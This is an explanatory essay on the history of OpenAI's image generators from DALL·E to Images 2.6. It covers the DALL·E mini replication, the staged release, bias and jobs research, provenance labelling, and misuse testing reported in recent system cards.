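The builders of DALL·E mini documented their work in unusual detail in Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*. They built the model during a community event run by Google Cloud and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was 27 times smaller than DALL·E, and they trained it on about 15 million captioned images, compared with DALL·E's 250 million.

They saved most of the work by starting from parts other people had already trained. A language model called BART processed the caption, a VQGAN handled the images, and CLIP picked the best 8 of every 128 pictures. The VQGAN represented each picture with 256 tokens instead of the dVAE's 1,024, so the model had a quarter as many predictions to make, but each token had to cover four times the area.

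Training took three days on one TPU v3-8, a Google machine with eight processor cores for AI work. At $2.40 an hour, that comes to about $173, and the builders put the cost at under $200. Experiments during development would have added about $1,000, but the builders got the machine time for free.

The result could draw a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado. It failed completely at "a logo of a computer", though "an illustration of a computer" worked. Animals usually looked unrealistic and people came out badly, even after the builders had spent about 20 hours training the VQGAN further, partly to improve its faces. They judged DALL·E's pictures to be "of a much higher quality" than their own, which they considered slightly better than DALLE-pytorch's.

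### How much time did withholding buy?

Withholding DALL·E delayed public access to a crude copy by about six months. But the crude copies couldn't draw faces, so they were not much use for faking a photograph of a politician. They are therefore weak evidence about whether withholding DALL·E prevented harm.

Models of similar quality took longer, though it's hard to say how much. CogView's developers reported in May 2021 that it beat DALL·E on the automatic FID score when the images from both models were blurred. They relied on the figures in OpenAI's paper because they couldn't run DALL·E. Blurring also hides the fine detail that a convincing fake needs. The clearest end point is August 2022, nineteen months after the announcement, when Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion. Anyone with a good home graphics card could then run a generator clearly better than DALL·E.

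Nineteen months is therefore a generous upper limit. Even if OpenAI had released DALL·E's weights, few people could have run a model of that size at home in 2021. Research groups and companies could have, and they lost the most from the decision to withhold them.

Although OpenAI withheld the model, its announcement also encouraged others to build similar ones. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it published a document on the new model's risks. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI warned in the document that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar technology. That warning applies at least as well to the 2021 post and the paper that followed it. Four of the five projects in the table borrowed DALL·E's name.

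Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 "because they were seeing that others were catching up".

A delay is also more useful if someone uses the time to study the model, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any study in 2021 of DALL·E's biases or its effect on illustrators.

### From a few hundred users to four billion images a week

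OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in stages, which it had not done with DALL·E. In February 2022, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws (red teaming). One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. Vox reported that about 400 people had access at first, all for non-commercial use. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, and the company was starting to add up to 1,000 people a week. It opened a wider beta in July and dropped the waiting list in September.

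DALL·E 3 came out in 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and later named this line of models GPT Image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the GPT-4o generator with "DALL·E, which operates as a diffusion model", meaning one that gradually turns random noise into a picture. That description fits DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, but the original DALL·E was autoregressive, meaning that it predicted one token after another. GPT-4o's image generator is also autoregressive, so in this respect OpenAI had returned to its 2021 approach.

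The current version, Images 2.6, came out on 4 November 2026. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that rate, they make as many images in under eight minutes as DALL·E 2's first users made in six weeks. OpenAI still keeps the weights private.

### Bias: studied, but in later models

Outsiders studied the question first. DALL·E mini's builders reported in 2021 that their model mostly drew doctors, engineers and scientists as white men, and nurses and secretaries as women. Their evidence was rough because the model drew faces so poorly, and they couldn't tell whether the bias came from their data, their own training or the components they had borrowed, including CLIP. Students later used the public demo for an audit and wrote model cards for the system, according to a comment by Amanda Stent under the Weights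 & Biases report.

OpenAI published its own account with DALL·E 2, in a risk document that used the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias. OpenAI also reported that removing sexual images from the training data, a safety measure meant partly to protect women, had made the model produce fewer pictures of women in general.

OpenAI explained this more fully in a June 2022 post on how it had filtered the data. The request "a ceo" produced more men than women without the filters, and almost only men with them. The likely causes are that sexual images on the internet show women more often than men, and that the filters themselves may wrongly flag more pictures of women. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the data and "man" 6% less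 frequent. If the two words had started out equally common, filtering would have left about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". The change for "a ceo" was far larger, so an average over the whole dataset can hide big changes in particular requests.

OpenAI responded by reweighting the remaining images. If a filter removes half of the pictures of women and none of the pictures of men, counting each remaining picture of a woman twice during training restores the original balance. This corrects the imbalance the filter caused, but not the one already present in images from the internet, which produced the surplus of male executives. For the next model, OpenAI loosened the filters, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

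In July 2022, OpenAI made a more visible change. When a request described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system now produced a more varied set of people. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not give the starting percentage, so the rise could have been from 1% of users to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation was internal and recorded users' impressions of the images, not who appeared in them.

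OpenAI wrote only that it had applied the technique "at the system level". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 179* lists a New Scientist report that the tool seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's requests. If so, OpenAI had changed the requests the model received without changing the model's own associations.

Outside researchers continued to find stereotypes. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws on tests that found them in Stable Diffusion and, despite OpenAI's safeguards, in DALL·E 2. According to the brief, such images could affect how people treat each other, because psychologists have found that repeatedly seeing stereotyped images, real or fake, hardens the categories people sort each other into, and that stereotypes predict discrimination and hostility.

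The best measurements came in 2025, when OpenAI compared GPT-4o's image generator with DALL·E 3. It used requests that leave a person's appearance open, such as "a doctor", and ran each one 20 times. These are the results for pictures of individuals:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
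| Requests that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Requests that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

The new model did better on every measure. The improvement was large for race but much smaller for gender. In 54% of the requests, all 20 pictures showed the same gender.

OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly results are spread. If a share p of the people are male and the rest are female, it is

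H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. A split of 79% to 21% gives 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI calculated the entropy for each request separately and then averaged the results, as its description suggests. A model that drew men for nearly every "engineer" and women for nearly every "nurse" would have a low average even if it drew a fair number of women overall.

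OpenAI wrote that the data did not imply a single correct balance and that it planned further work, especially on gender. Its figures would be difficult to compare with another company's. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford HAI, had told Vox in 2022 that the industry had no standard way to measure such bias.

With this work OpenAI did much of what it had promised on bias, but too late to inform anyone about the original model. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the policy researchers credited on the DALL·E post, told Vox in 2021 that OpenAI's strategy had so far been to let outsiders study bias while it was already releasing a model to customers, and said "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI did change it to some extent for DALL·E 2, which a red team examined before customers got access.

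### Jobs: warnings, but no study of image makers

The DALL·E 2 risk document had an "Economic" section, as Fawzi noted in *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue from April 2022. In that section, OpenAI wrote that the model could displace designers, photographers, models, editors and artists by making tasks such as photo editing and stock photography more efficient, but might also make new kinds of art possible. This was more specific than the 2021 paragraph, but it was still a prediction without supporting data.

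OpenAI's staff made similar remarks in public that year. Altman wrote that DALL·E 2 could be an "early example of the impact of AI on labor markets", The Decoder reported. Marketing Brew's *How much should graphic designers worry about DALL-E 2* (2022) quoted him as expecting many new jobs but thinking it important to be honest that AI would make some jobs "not very relevant". Andrew Mayne, OpenAI's science communicator, hoped artists would use the model as a tool.

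OpenAI does not appear to have published a study of what its image models have done to illustrators, designers or photographers. Its best-known work on employment is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), co-written by Pamela Mishkin, who is also credited on the DALL·E post. The paper estimates which tasks in each occupation a language model could speed up, but does not measure anyone's pay or commissions.

Some outsiders have tried to measure the effect. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), studied job posts on a large online freelancing platform. After image generators came out, posts for image-making work fell by 17% compared with posts for work that AI was less able to do. This is fairly good evidence, since a general slump in freelancing would have hit both kinds of work. But their data end in 2023, when the generators were much weaker, and cover only freelance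 work, so they would miss a staff designer who keeps her job and makes twice as many pictures.

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, and 26% of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower.

Both results support the same conclusion. OpenAI is better placed than either group to find out more, because it can see what its users ask for and which of them are businesses. The 4 billion images a week are not conclusive evidence on their own, because nobody would have paid an illustrator for most of them.

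OpenAI has made one concession to artists. In 2025, it set GPT-4o's image generator to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, citing concerns in the "creative community". The rule may protect some artists' commissions, but OpenAI presented it as a cautious first step while it learned how artists used the tool. It did not estimate what artists stood to lose.

### The longer-term ethical challenges

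No OpenAI publication clearly fulfills the third promise, and it's hard to say what would, because OpenAI never named the challenges. The closest is probably a remark in the DALL·E 2 risk document, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that such models "could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". If any photograph might be fake, people may also stop believing real ones, and filtering individual pictures wouldn't prevent that.

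To address this problem, OpenAI labels its images with C2PA metadata, a standard record of where an image came from. Because this metadata can get lost when people copy or edit an image, OpenAI now also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These tools help identify OpenAI's own images, but they don't measure whether people trust photographs less than they did in 2021, which is the sort of question the promised analysis might have covered.

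### Misuse takes over

The DALL·E 2 document discussed misuse, which the 2021 paragraph had left out, and misuse soon became OpenAI's main concern. By July 2022, the company was rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. In 2025, it relaxed the second restriction and let GPT-4o's image generator depict adult public figures, within limits on sexual, violent and hateful content. Anyone who objected could opt out. OpenAI argued that this allowed satire and educational uses.

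The system cards of 2026 are almost entirely about misuse. For its April *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran 3,112 requests designed to produce forbidden images through the model's standard mode. The model made 685 such images, and the safety systems caught all but 27. OpenAI also asked a bioweapons expert to check whether the model could draw useful instructions for making dangerous substances. In a few cases, the expert judged the pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice, so OpenAI added a filter for them.

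OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, includes a similar set of tests. The better of its two models let through forbidden images for 1.09% of hostile requests, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. The results cover sexual, hateful, violent, extremist and political images, among others.

Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 system card has a section on jobs or on bias in ordinary requests. The test for hateful images does not measure this bias, because a model could pass it and still draw every doctor as a man. OpenAI had published figures on this kind of bias in March 2025 and named the measures it would use to track progress, but the two cards do not show whether there has been any. Images 2.6 also has a system card, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards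 and the labelling of images.
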